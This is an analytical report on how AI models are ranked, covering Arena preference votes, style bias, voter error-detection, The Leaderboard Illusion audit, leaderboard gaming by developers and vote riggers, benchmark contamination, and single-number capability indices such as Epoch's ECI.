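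Those win rates don't account for other differences between the answers. In the regression, which adjusts for them, every coefficient for tone was less than a fifth of the one for length. The number of emojis had almost no effect, although Surge AI lists emojis among the easiest ways to climb the ranking. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for tone, emojis and formatting, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped, while Claude 3.7 rose.

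Warmth differs from flattery, since a cheerful answer can still contradict the user. Chen and colleagues did not measure whether voters prefer answers that agree with them.

### Most prompts are not very hard

Style influences votes more when two answers are otherwise equally good. If both models write a decent birthday message, the visitor can only choose by taste. This probably happens often on Arena's text leaderboard, which Arena introduces with the question "Which model is the best at everyday chat?" In November 2025, only about a third of prompts were hard by Arena's definition, and 5.5% were expert-level.

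Rankings can change a lot on the expert prompts. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared 139 models' scores on general and expert prompts in December 2025, with style control applied:

| | General prompts | Expert prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,460 | 1,545 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1,465 | 1,440 |
| Predicted win rate for Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 65% |

Voters rated these two models almost equally on general prompts but clearly preferred Claude Opus 4.5 on expert prompts. That preference has little effect on the overall ranking because few votes come from expert prompts. If they supply 5.5% of the votes, the 110-point swing towards Claude Opus 4.5 moves the overall gap by only about six points.

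Models that reason before answering tended to gain points on expert prompts (a median of 15), while other models tended to lose points (a median of nine). One exception was Claude Opus 4.5, which gained 85 points without extended reasoning and only 52 with it.

Prompt difficulty also depends on who is asking. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research group, rated 61% of medical professionals' questions about their own field as highly difficult, and 51% of legal professionals' questions about theirs. Non-experts asked easier questions on the same subjects. An arena used mainly by doctors would therefore have harder prompts than one used mainly by non-experts, and it might well rank a different model first.

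### Do voters notice mistakes?

Surge AI claims that Arena's voters skim two answers for a couple of seconds and pick the more impressive one. In one of its examples, the winning answer said that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The rectangular pan is almost twice as big. Surge AI reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them.

The cake pan example shows a clear mistake, but many of the other disagreements may be matters of taste. The 52% figure would be easier to interpret if we also knew how often two careful readers disagree. Surge AI also sells evaluation work that competes with Arena's.

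Voters in another arena were more attentive than this criticism suggests. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a four-day experiment run online and at a conference on language models. The organisers mixed in battles where one answer was off-topic, and voters passed 100 of these 102 checks. However, only 1,291 of the 1,685 ordinary votes passed the organisers' other checks, such as whether the voter had had time to read both answers. People at such a conference may also be more careful than Arena's usual visitors.

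An off-topic answer is much easier to spot than a wrong date. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports a fact-check of 50 conversations. Twelve responses made factual claims, and nine of those responses contained at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book by a real author. In two cases, the user picked the option with the most mistakes. By contrast, a user who knew a lot about Italian comics kept testing the model until it made something up.

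Experts also miss errors. According to *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), individual annotators who check medical answers are likely to overlook mistakes that an adjudicator later confirms. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to rate deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. When several qualities were rated separately instead of in one overall verdict, language models became better at judging accuracy, but crowd workers did not improve significantly.

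The largest study is by Arena itself. In July 2026, Arena extracted the claims that someone could check on the web from about 130,000 text battles and had AI search agents estimate how likely each claim was to be true. Responses contained five claims on average, and 87% of claims were true. If errors were independent, about half of answers with five claims would contain at least one false claim.

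Models' factual accuracy correlated positively but only weakly with their scores from votes. When Arena gave accuracy more weight, OpenAI's and xAI's models rose or stayed level, and Anthropic's and Google's fell or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 fell sharply.

Voters may overlook errors, or they may notice them and care more about something else. Someone may see a wrong date in a travel plan and still prefer that plan because the hotels are better. Either way, a high score from votes is little assurance that a model gets its facts right. Arena now offers a version of the ranking in which accuracy counts for 25%, but users have to switch it on.

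These studies looked at facts, so they don't show how often voters notice a broken constraint. That probably depends on the constraint. A missing table is obvious, but few people would count the words in an email to find that it has 96 instead of 80.

### What a vote on one answer can't show

Text Arena's tasks are also much smaller than those in the Artificial Analysis index. At max effort, Claude Fable 5.1 cost a median of $0.46 per task on Arena's text leaderboard in November. Artificial Analysis (2026) put its cost at $7.63 per task on the index, about 17 times as much.

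Small differences in reliability hardly affect votes on short answers but add up over a long task. Suppose Model A gets 99.5% of steps right and Model B gets 99%. If each answer is a single step, and voters notice every mistake but otherwise choose at random, Model A wins 50.25% of votes, a lead of less than two Arena points. That is far too small to separate the models on the leaderboard. On 100-step tasks with no chance to repair mistakes, Model A finishes 61% and Model B 37%.

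Visitors also often vote before they know whether an answer works. Someone who asks for a plan to move a company's files to a new server can tell whether the plan is clear, but may not notice a missing step until halfway through the move. Agent Arena avoids part of this problem because its users give the model a whole task. This may be partly why its coding ranking is closer to the Artificial Analysis index than the text ranking is.

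### The case for the voters

Tests also have gaps, because people often ask for things that have no answer key, such as "make this sound less grumpy" or "help me decide where to go in May". *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* examined 50 conversations and found that most questions were about recommendations, feelings or opinions rather than facts. The person asking can also tell whether an explanation is clear to them, which a rubric writer can only guess.

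*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) reports such gaps in ten standard benchmarks, mostly older tests of facts, maths and reasoning. The researchers broke a model's internal activity down into thousands of labelled concepts and measured how strongly each benchmark's questions activated each one. Some of the least covered concepts were about the conversation itself, such as referring back to what the user said or keeping professional boundaries during role-play. Newer benchmarks such as MultiChallenge do test whether a model uses what the user said earlier.

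Arena's method also has strengths. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out, voting is blind, and a large and changing public judges the same models over many months. Bakshi and colleagues note that votes agreed with expert judgement in the original Chatbot Arena paper.

A draft paper by the University of Toronto economist Caoui suggests that voters care mostly about a model's ability, but also quite a lot about other things. Caoui used Arena data to estimate how much better off newer models make their users. Improvements in the models' intelligence accounted for 61% of the average user's gain, and for 71% in coding.

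Arena doesn't regard that as a flaw. In its July article on factuality, Arena argues that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do" because a chatbot has to communicate well, though it admits that style can hide errors. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), a ranking based purely on accuracy would have its own problem, because the easiest way for a model to avoid false claims is to make none. Arena suggests that most people would prefer a very helpful answer that is 90% true to a completely true one that contains very little, unless the stakes are extremely high.

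That view is reasonable for a restaurant recommendation, but less so for a drug dose. The user also may not know which tenth of the answer is false.

Critics say that votes measure how persuasive a model is. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) write that preference leaderboards reflect what persuades typical users on typical queries, not performance in long tasks that matter. They also argue that human-level general AI is mathematically impossible. Their evidence about Arena comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which documented private testing and unequal access to data. Neither problem shows that voters choose the more persuasive answer over the better one. Landgrebe and Smith are just as critical of benchmarks, mainly because of contamination, so their essay doesn't support trusting tests instead.

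The evidence from fact-checking is a stronger argument against treating votes as a measure of capability. A vote shows which answer a person preferred, which is useful to anyone building a chatbot, but it shows which model is more capable only if the voter can tell which answer is better. People can usually judge a birthday message or a web page they can click through, but often not the answer to a legal question outside their field.

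### OpenAI's models in autumn 2026

Of the five models that Souissi compared, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol ranked much lower on Arena's text leaderboard than on the index. The difference in Arena points was smaller than the difference in rank might suggest. GPT-6 Astra was roughly 50 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon, so it would still be expected to win about 43% of votes between the two. A modest disadvantage could cause a gap of that size, since a typical difference in response length alone was worth 43 points in 2024.

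Low effort is not the explanation for GPT-6 Astra, because Arena tested it at max.

The best-supported explanation is that voters and tests judge the models on different kinds of tasks. GPT-6 Astra is closer to Gemini 4 Carbon when Arena counts only software and IT prompts, and both OpenAI models rank much higher for building websites and for coding in Agent Arena than for text. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5 models and its o3 and o4 reasoning models showed a similar pattern in December 2025, scoring 14 to 35 points higher on expert prompts than on general ones, according to LMArena. The website and agent rankings also have different users from the text ranking, and Agent Arena uses a different scoring method, so the tasks may not explain the whole difference.

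Factual accuracy may play a part too. Arena's July audit found that OpenAI's newest models were generally more accurate than Anthropic's but less popular with voters. The audit didn't cover GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. Artificial Analysis found that on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, GPT-6 Astra still guessed on 51% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly instead of admitting that it didn't know, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

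The idea that voters find GPT-6 Astra's answers too short is mostly conjecture. OpenAI says it trained the model to include only the context that matters and not to repeat information unnecessarily, which could put off voters who like long answers. Artificial Analysis found that the model used about a third as many output tokens per task as Claude Fable 5.1, but those counts include reasoning, so they don't show how long its final answers are.

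Style control should also remove much of any penalty for short answers. Arena seems to apply it to the text leaderboard by default, since it made an exception for search in 2025. Style control doesn't cover tone, so GPT-6 Astra could still lose votes for a cool tone. Checking this would require measuring the tone of its answers.

Waiting time is another possible reason. GPT-6 Astra is slow to start its answers at max effort, and some visitors may vote against it for that reason. Scale AI adjusted for loading time in its own voting platform, SEAL Showdown, but this doesn't show how much loading time affects votes on Arena.

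The choice of voters may also matter. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) ranked OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat first in September 2025, ahead of Claude Opus 4.1. Arena's November 2026 list reverses that order, with two versions of Claude Opus 4.1 at 86th and 92nd and GPT-5 Chat at 126th. The platforms collected their votes at different times and adjust for different things, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the voters, but it does show that voters don't always rank OpenAI's models below Anthropic's.

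## Can a model rise in the rankings without getting better?

Developers can raise a model's rank by testing many versions and publishing only the best score, or by training it for one particular leaderboard. On sites such as Arena, outsiders can also try to rig the votes. The most detailed evidence comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the 2025 audit of Arena, and from Arena's reply to it.

### What the audit found

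The audit covers about two million battles and 243 models from 42 developers. The researchers combined published votes, the leaderboard's update history, prompts Arena sent to their own models, and 5,800 battles they collected from the site in early 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They disclose this and say they began looking into Arena when one of Cohere's models seemed to appear there less often than its rivals.

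Their best-known finding is that a developer could test several variants privately and see all their scores, while the public saw only the score of a model the developer chose to release. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, ten from Google, and none from academic labs. These counts are approximate because the researchers identified who owned each unreleased model by asking it who had made it, and models sometimes answer wrongly.

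Developers also received very different amounts of data. Developers of proprietary models, which they keep on their own servers, received 61.4% of it. Those of the 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7%, and those of 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. OpenAI and Google each received about 20%. One reason is that Arena picked some models far more often than others. A model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day, compared with 3.3% for one from the start-up Reka.

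This data is useful because some prompts are repeated. About 7.3% of the prompts Cohere's models received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

Arena had also almost entirely stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. It had retired 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones. A retired model keeps a score based on old prompts, which can be unfair when the prompts change. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% to 44%. A model especially good at Russian would have gained from this change only if Arena had still been showing it.

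### Training on Arena's data

To find out how much Arena data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a seven-billion-parameter Cohere model for 1,300 steps each, varying only how much of the training data came from Arena. They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users, with GPT-4o as the judge, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

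| Share of training data from Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. *The Leaderboard Illusion* interprets this as a sign of overfitting to Arena. That may be partly right, but training on real users' questions could also make a model better at answering real users, and nobody would expect it to add much general knowledge. A better check would have been a different test of open-ended answers, with prompts from people who don't use Arena.

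### Arena's reply

Arena disputed six claims:

| Claim | Arena's reply |
| --- | --- |
| Open-source models get less than 9% of the data | Open models of all kinds get 40.9% |
| Private tests can add 100 points to a score | The effect is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and fresh votes remove it |
| Two copies of the same model got different scores | Their confidence intervals overlap |
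| Only favoured developers get private tests | Any developer can have them if there is capacity, and Cohere had nine in early 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI |
| The policy on private tests was unstated | Arena had published it in March 2024 |
| Arena data can improve performance by 112% | The experiment used ArenaHard and an LLM judge, not Arena's voters |

The first disagreement is mostly about definitions. The audit's figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's 40.9%.

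Both sides are partly right about private tests. Arena had a published policy, but it also promised in its reply that a future version would "explicitly state" that developers may test several variants. Smaller developers could easily have missed this option.

Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B scored 1,052 and 1,069 on Arena. The 17-point gap is within the combined margin of error of about 30 points, so it isn't evidence of a fault in Arena's scoring. But four other models ranked between the two copies, so a developer that could publish the higher score and withdraw the lower one would have gained those places by luck.

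In its first response on social media, Arena stressed that it publishes a score only for the model that a developer releases. Willison, an independent AI researcher, similarly pointed out that this doesn't stop the developer from releasing whichever variant scored best.

### How much does picking the best score add?

Suppose a developer tests several variants that voters would like equally well in the long run. Each score is still a little too high or too low by chance, and the developer picks the highest. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the expected excess depends only on the number of variants and the standard error. An Arena score with a margin of ±9 points has a standard error of about 4.6 points, which gives:

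| Equally good variants | Excess in standard errors | Excess in Arena points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 9 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 10 |

A nine-point lead corresponds to a win rate of only 51%, but on 22 November 2026, nine more points would have moved Gemini 4 Argon from second place to first and Claude Fable 5.2 from eighth to fifth.

Arena's figure of 11 points is plausible. With 3,000 votes and 35% ties, a similar calculation for 50 variants also gives about 11 points. The audit's larger figure is harder to defend. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned note defending Arena, points out that these gains depend entirely on the spread of the variants' scores in the simulation, which the researchers simply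 chose.

Votes cast after the developer has made its choice are free of this bias. If Arena scored the released model on those votes alone, the expected excess would be zero from the first vote, though the margin of error would be wide at first. If it adds them to the old votes, the excess shrinks gradually:

remaining excess = original excess × old votes / (old votes + fresh votes)

A margin of ±9 takes about 5,700 votes. Another 5,700 fresh votes would halve the nine-point excess, and about 46,000 would bring it below one point. Arena doesn't specify in its policy whether it keeps the old votes, but it has dropped them at least once. In July 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from that month onwards.

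Variants usually differ in quality too. If their true scores typically vary by ten points, the highest-scoring of 27 will appear about 22 points better than the average variant, and about 18 of those points will be real. Arena argues that one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model. But the real gain is only in how much voters prefer the chosen variant, and new votes from the same kind of voters will confirm it even if the variant is no better at anything else.

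### The Llama 4 Maverick case

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in early April 2025 and advertised an Arena score of 1,417, second only to Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), Meta disclosed in fine print that the version on Arena was an "experimental chat version" optimised for conversation. Developers could download only the standard version.

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles and added the standard version to the site. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customized "to optimize for human preference". The Verge noted that Meta hadn't explicitly broken LMArena's rules.

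By 12 April, the standard version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Most of the 30-place difference must come from the tuning. Luck in picking the best of 27 variants can't explain it, since nine points would usually move a model only a few places.

The case also shows that a model can rank too low on Arena. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* puts the standard version 15th of 101 models at its release on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses results from many benchmarks to estimate model ability and benchmark difficulty together. That is much better than its 32nd place on Arena, though the two lists contain different models.

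On 22 November 2026, the standard version ranked 260th of 427 on Arena. Most of that further drop is due to newer models that came out over the intervening year and a half.

### What Arena has changed

In May 2025, LMArena (2025) decided that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the released model's score would be provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. In September, it extended this label, now called "preliminary", to every model that had been tested anonymously. The label is helpful, but 2,000 fresh votes don't remove much of the bias if the old votes still count. In LMArena's example of 50 tests and 3,000 votes, more than six of the 11 points of bias would remain.

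Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) also has a rule for cases like Maverick. If a developer launches a model early on Arena and then releases a different version to the public, Arena removes the model until it can test the public one.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* made five recommendations. The table compares them with the current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*:

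| Recommendation | Current policy |
| --- | --- |
| Publish the scores of all variants permanently | No. Results for unreleased models go only to the developer |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit, only Arena's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No. Arena may retire a model if, for example, a newer version exists |
| Choose pairs so as to reduce uncertainty | Partly. Public models usually have equal chances, and the score calculation corrects for exceptions |
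| List every retired model | Yes, since June 2025 |

Arena is now more open about which models it removes, but developers can still try many variants and release the best. Arena also still shares conversations with developers who test unreleased models, to help them improve those models.

In May 2025, LMArena said it would share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July, but its current policy promises only "a fraction of the data".

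### Rigged votes

Arena hides the models' names to stop people from voting for a favourite. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that this protection is weak, because models' answers have recognisable patterns. A simple program could detect with more than 95% accuracy whether a particular model had written an answer.

In the researchers' simulation, moving a model from second place to first took about 700 dishonest votes, and moving one from fifth to first took about 3,100. Casting those 3,100 votes meant sending about 206,000 prompts, because the attacker had to wait for the right model to appear.

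In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated several kinds of manipulation on a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes for 55 models. Dishonest votes alone raised some models by up to 20 places. Such votes can raise a model's rank even when they are cast in battles between two other models, because the Bradley-Terry formula links all the scores. For example, a vote for a weak model over the promoted model's close rival lowers the rival's score.

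Honest votes can also distort the ranking if someone chooses prompts that favor one model. A person who wants to help a model that is unusually good at Korean can ask every question in Korean and vote for the better answer. Adding copies of a suitable competitor raised one model by 15 places. Combining the methods raised models by up to 45 places.

These results are for a small data set. Fleisig and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 manipulated votes, about 10% of the total. The same share of Arena's text votes in November 2026 would be more than 900,000. However, manipulated votes amounting to under 2% of the total were often enough to raise a model two or three places. New models are also easier to move because they have few votes.

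Both studies worked offline and didn't touch the real leaderboard. Arena's developers said in January 2025 that they knew of no attempt to manipulate it, which doesn't rule out attempts that nobody noticed. Arena's defences by May 2025 included:

- automatic checks that a visitor is human
- a daily limit on votes from each internet address
- filters for suspicious voters and for overly common prompts
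- a delay before new scores appear, so that staff can look into problems

In September 2025, it added its filter for abnormal voting patterns. These measures make a large attack slow and expensive. They are less likely to catch a small group of fans who vote at a normal pace, or someone who votes honestly on carefully chosen prompts.

### Leaked questions and training for the test

Benchmarks have no voters to imitate or bribe, but many of them have public questions. Contamination raises a score when a model has seen some of those questions, or their answers, in training. If the model gets every leaked question right, then

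score = c + (1 − c) × p

where c is the share of questions that leaked and p is the model's score on the others. A model that would score 58% on a clean test gets 62% if a tenth of the questions leaked, which puts it ahead of a clean model with 60%. Weaker models gain the most. With the same leak, a model that would score 30% gains seven points, but one that would score 80% gains only two.

The effect of training on test questions is hard to measure because developers seldom publish their training data. After the release of Llama 4, rumours spread that Meta had trained it on such questions. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, said this was "simply not true", but outsiders could not check.

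One check for contamination is to compare a model's results on public and unpublished tasks, as METR did for Claude Opus 4.6. But even a large gap doesn't prove contamination, because the public tasks may suit the model better.

A developer can also train for a test without seeing any of its questions, as long as it knows what kind to expect. The effect can be large, as it was when AI21 Labs trained a small model on constraints like those in IFBench. In both that experiment and a similar one by Cohere using Arena data, the model improved most on prompts like those it was trained on.

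### Choosing which scores to publish

Developers can also publish only their best results. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when Llama 4 came out, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, so each score may have been accurate, but no single model had achieved them all.

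Reporting only some benchmarks can mislead readers even when all of a developer's scores come from the same model. If two equally good models take 20 benchmarks, each will lead on about ten by chance, so either developer could publish a table showing only the benchmarks its model won.

Picking the best of many variants also inflates benchmark scores. All the variants take the same tasks, so a lucky choice of tasks helps them all equally, and only luck in individual attempts separates equally good variants. If a test has 100 tasks and a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across them, the best of 27 equally good variants will score about eight percentage points too high on a single run. Averaging five attempts per task reduces the excess to less than four points.

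### Private tests, new questions and outside runs

Evaluators have three main ways to protect a benchmark, and each leaves something open:

| Protection | What it prevents | What it can't prevent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping the questions private | Training on the exact questions from public sources | Training on similar questions |
| Replacing the questions regularly | Benefits from old questions in the training data | Training for the same kind of question |
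| Having an outsider run the test | Publishing a lucky run or the score of an unreleased version | Training on public questions |

To test a proprietary model on private questions, an evaluator usually has to send them to the developer's servers, as Arena does with its users' prompts, and trust the developer not to keep them for training. Outsiders also can't check a private answer key for mistakes.

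Replacing questions, as LiveBench does, makes it harder to compare models over time, because a new set may be easier or harder than the last. Evaluators can solve this by running older models on the new set, if those models are still available.

An outside test of the released model would have immediately exposed a substitution like Maverick's. But an evaluator's own choices can also change a score. According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis changed which answer formats it accepted in April 2025, and the index score of Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model in the same family as Maverick, rose from 36 to 43 even though the model had not changed.

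### Which ranking is easier to distort?

Developers can game a public benchmark more easily than Arena. They can run the benchmark in private as often as they like, train on similar questions and publish the best result, and nobody else can count the attempts. On Arena, each variant needs at least 1,000 votes, and Arena knows how many variants a developer has tried, though it doesn't publish the number.

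Outsiders have a much better chance of changing a model's ranking on Arena, where anyone can vote. To change a benchmark score measured by an independent evaluator, they would have to break into the evaluator's systems.

| Method | What it takes | Estimated or observed effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best of 27 equal variants on Arena | 27 private tests | About 9 Arena points |
| Best of 27 equal variants on a 100-task benchmark | 27 private runs | About 8 percentage points |
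| Tuning a special version for voters | Extra training, and a rule that allows it | 2nd place instead of 32nd |
| Training for a known test | 180 training steps on a small model | 16 points on IFBench |
| Rigging votes | About 3,100 votes and 206,000 prompts | 5th place to 1st in a simulation |

The harm to users also varies. Someone who picks the top model on Arena because of nine points it gained by chance loses very little, since voters would hardly notice the difference. Rigged votes can do more harm if they raise a weak model's rank a lot, but a later count of honest votes can correct the ranking. Maverick's case was worse for developers who had chosen the model for its Arena rank, because they couldn't get the version that Arena had ranked.

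Training for a test can make the model itself worse, as it did with the Qwen model that answered "China" instead of writing a chapter. A better-designed test would have revealed the problem, but anyone using the model would still have got the one-word answer.

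## Can one number summarise what a model can do?

Many people who consult a ranking want one overall score, and several organisations publish one. Artificial Analysis's index is a weighted average of several benchmark scores. Epoch AI uses a statistical formula to estimate each model's overall ability from the available benchmark results. Both approaches make most sense if a model that does well on one kind of test tends to do well on the others.

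### Scores on different tests rise together

Models do tend to follow this pattern. Epoch AI compared benchmarks in pairs and found a median correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same category and 0.68 between tests in different categories. As with Kendall's tau, 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 would mean no relation between them. So a model's rank on a maths test predicts its rank on a coding test nearly as well as its rank on a second coding test would.

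Researchers can summarise many such correlations with principal component analysis. A computer looks for the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. That sum is the first component. The second component captures as much as possible of what is left, and so on. If every pair of k tests had the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variance would be

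share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

With 12 unrelated tests, the share would be only 8%. With 12 tests and a correlation of 0.79, it would be 81%.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found such a dominant component in 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) repeated the analysis with data from Artificial Analysis. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, also used Artificial Analysis data and counted each effort setting of a model separately. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, used older tests, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined the data behind Epoch AI's own index.

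| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the first component or factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 (with effort settings) | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least eight scores | Those created since 2023 | About half |

In people, the equivalent share is usually 40% to 50%. Ilić and Gignac suggest the figure for language models may be higher partly because benchmarks cover a narrower range of abilities than human intelligence tests. Breadth could also help explain why Epoch AI's share is the lowest, since its tests range from maths to video and computer use.

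### What the second component captures

Epoch AI's second component gives high weights to tests in which agents use computers or do office work, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard maths. The researcher showed the list to a colleague, who recognised Anthropic's Claude. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". The component was only just larger than one that might appear in random data.

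Krakauer found a different second component, which explained 7% of the variance. It separated school maths problems and short programming tasks from competition maths and graduate-level science. The two results don't contradict each other, because the studies share few benchmarks. Epoch AI left out benchmarks created before 2023, and four of Krakauer's five predate that year.

*BenchScope* (2026) applied the method to single tasks within BigCodeBench, a programming test. The second component separated models specialised in code from general-purpose ones. Only the first two components stayed the same when the researchers changed the set of models, so the rest may reflect the choice of models more than any lasting skill. In another data set, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that the first component rose clearly with the computing power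 used in training, while the second and third hardly rose.

If one number were enough, adding a second or third wouldn't improve predictions. Zhu tested this in the following way:

1. Hide one of the 12 benchmarks.
2. Summarise each model's results on the other 11, once with a single factor and once with three.
3. Predict the hidden scores from each summary, always testing on models that the fit had not used.
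4. Repeat with other benchmarks hidden.

With the simpler prediction methods, three factors predicted scores on four tests of paid or agent work better than one factor did, reducing the average squared error by about 4% of the variance in the scores. A single factor predicted better with two methods that were more flexible but less accurate overall. Models therefore seem to differ in more than one way, but the extra factors improve the average prediction only a little.

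It isn't yet known why one dimension explains so much. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it helps with all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding agents didn't make its models exceptional at advanced maths.

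Anyone with an unusual task has reason to care why models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. If the cause is a general ability, a high overall score is a good sign even for work that no benchmark covers. But if the cause is that developers have improved many separate abilities, the score is weak evidence of how well a model will do at something no developer has tried to improve.

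### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A weighted average is hard to use when models have taken different tests. A model that has taken only easy tests will have a high average, and one that has taken only hard tests a low one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solve this by estimating the difficulty of the tests along with the ability of the models. Google DeepMind paid for the work, and two of the five researchers are from there. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same basic formula:

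expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The curve is S-shaped. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%, one far below it close to 0%, and one far above it close to 100%. The slope controls how quickly the score rises in between. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two tests of equal difficulty (145.4 on the ECI scale), WeirdML, which sets unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, which consists of visual puzzles:

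| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models more sharply than WeirdML when their ability is close to the test's difficulty, but it soon becomes useless for weaker or stronger models. WeirdML can separate models across a wider range of ability.

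Nobody knows C, D or α in advance, so a computer searches for the values that together best reproduce all the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. That is enough because different models took some of the same tests. If one model took tests 1 and 2, and another took tests 2 and 3, test 2 links the two models, much as shared opponents link models in an arena.

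The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, because a score near 0% or 100% is little help in estimating how strong the model is.

For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation in results on average. Ho and colleagues also found that their single ability number accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. This is one of the better arguments for an overall score, since the score predicted a different kind of measurement better than most single tests did.

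Ho and colleagues nevertheless write that AI capabilities "cannot be fully described by a single number", and their prediction errors varied by model family. Claude models did better than predicted on the software tasks in SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the score. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves and entering both roughly doubles its influence, even though this adds no new questions. The ECI is meant to measure general ability, so Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being excellent in its own field.

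### Models released in the same month

Most of these studies compare models released over several years. A model from 2026 beats one from 2023 on almost any test, so scores on different tests correlate strongly even if the tests measure different skills. Epoch AI makes the same point about its own correlations.

Suppose each test score is the sum of a model's general ability and a skill that matters only for that test. The specific skills have a standard deviation of 5 points. The correlation between two tests then depends on how much general ability varies among the models:

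| Models compared | Standard deviation of general ability | Correlation between two tests | Pairs of models in the same order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several years of releases | 20 points | 20² / (20² + 5²) = 0.94 | 89% |
| Releases from one month | 3 points | 3² / (3² + 5²) = 0.26 | 59% |

The tests are the same in both rows. For models from a single month, they agree on the order of a pair only slightly more often than a coin toss would. (The last column assumes that scores follow a bell curve.)

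Zhu found that release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the dominant factor. After Zhu removed this time trend, the factor's share of the variance the tests have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. One dimension still dominates, so the correlations aren't only due to newer models being better. But the 96 entries include weak models and low effort settings, and we can't infer much about the order of the top five from a strong factor in such a mixed group.

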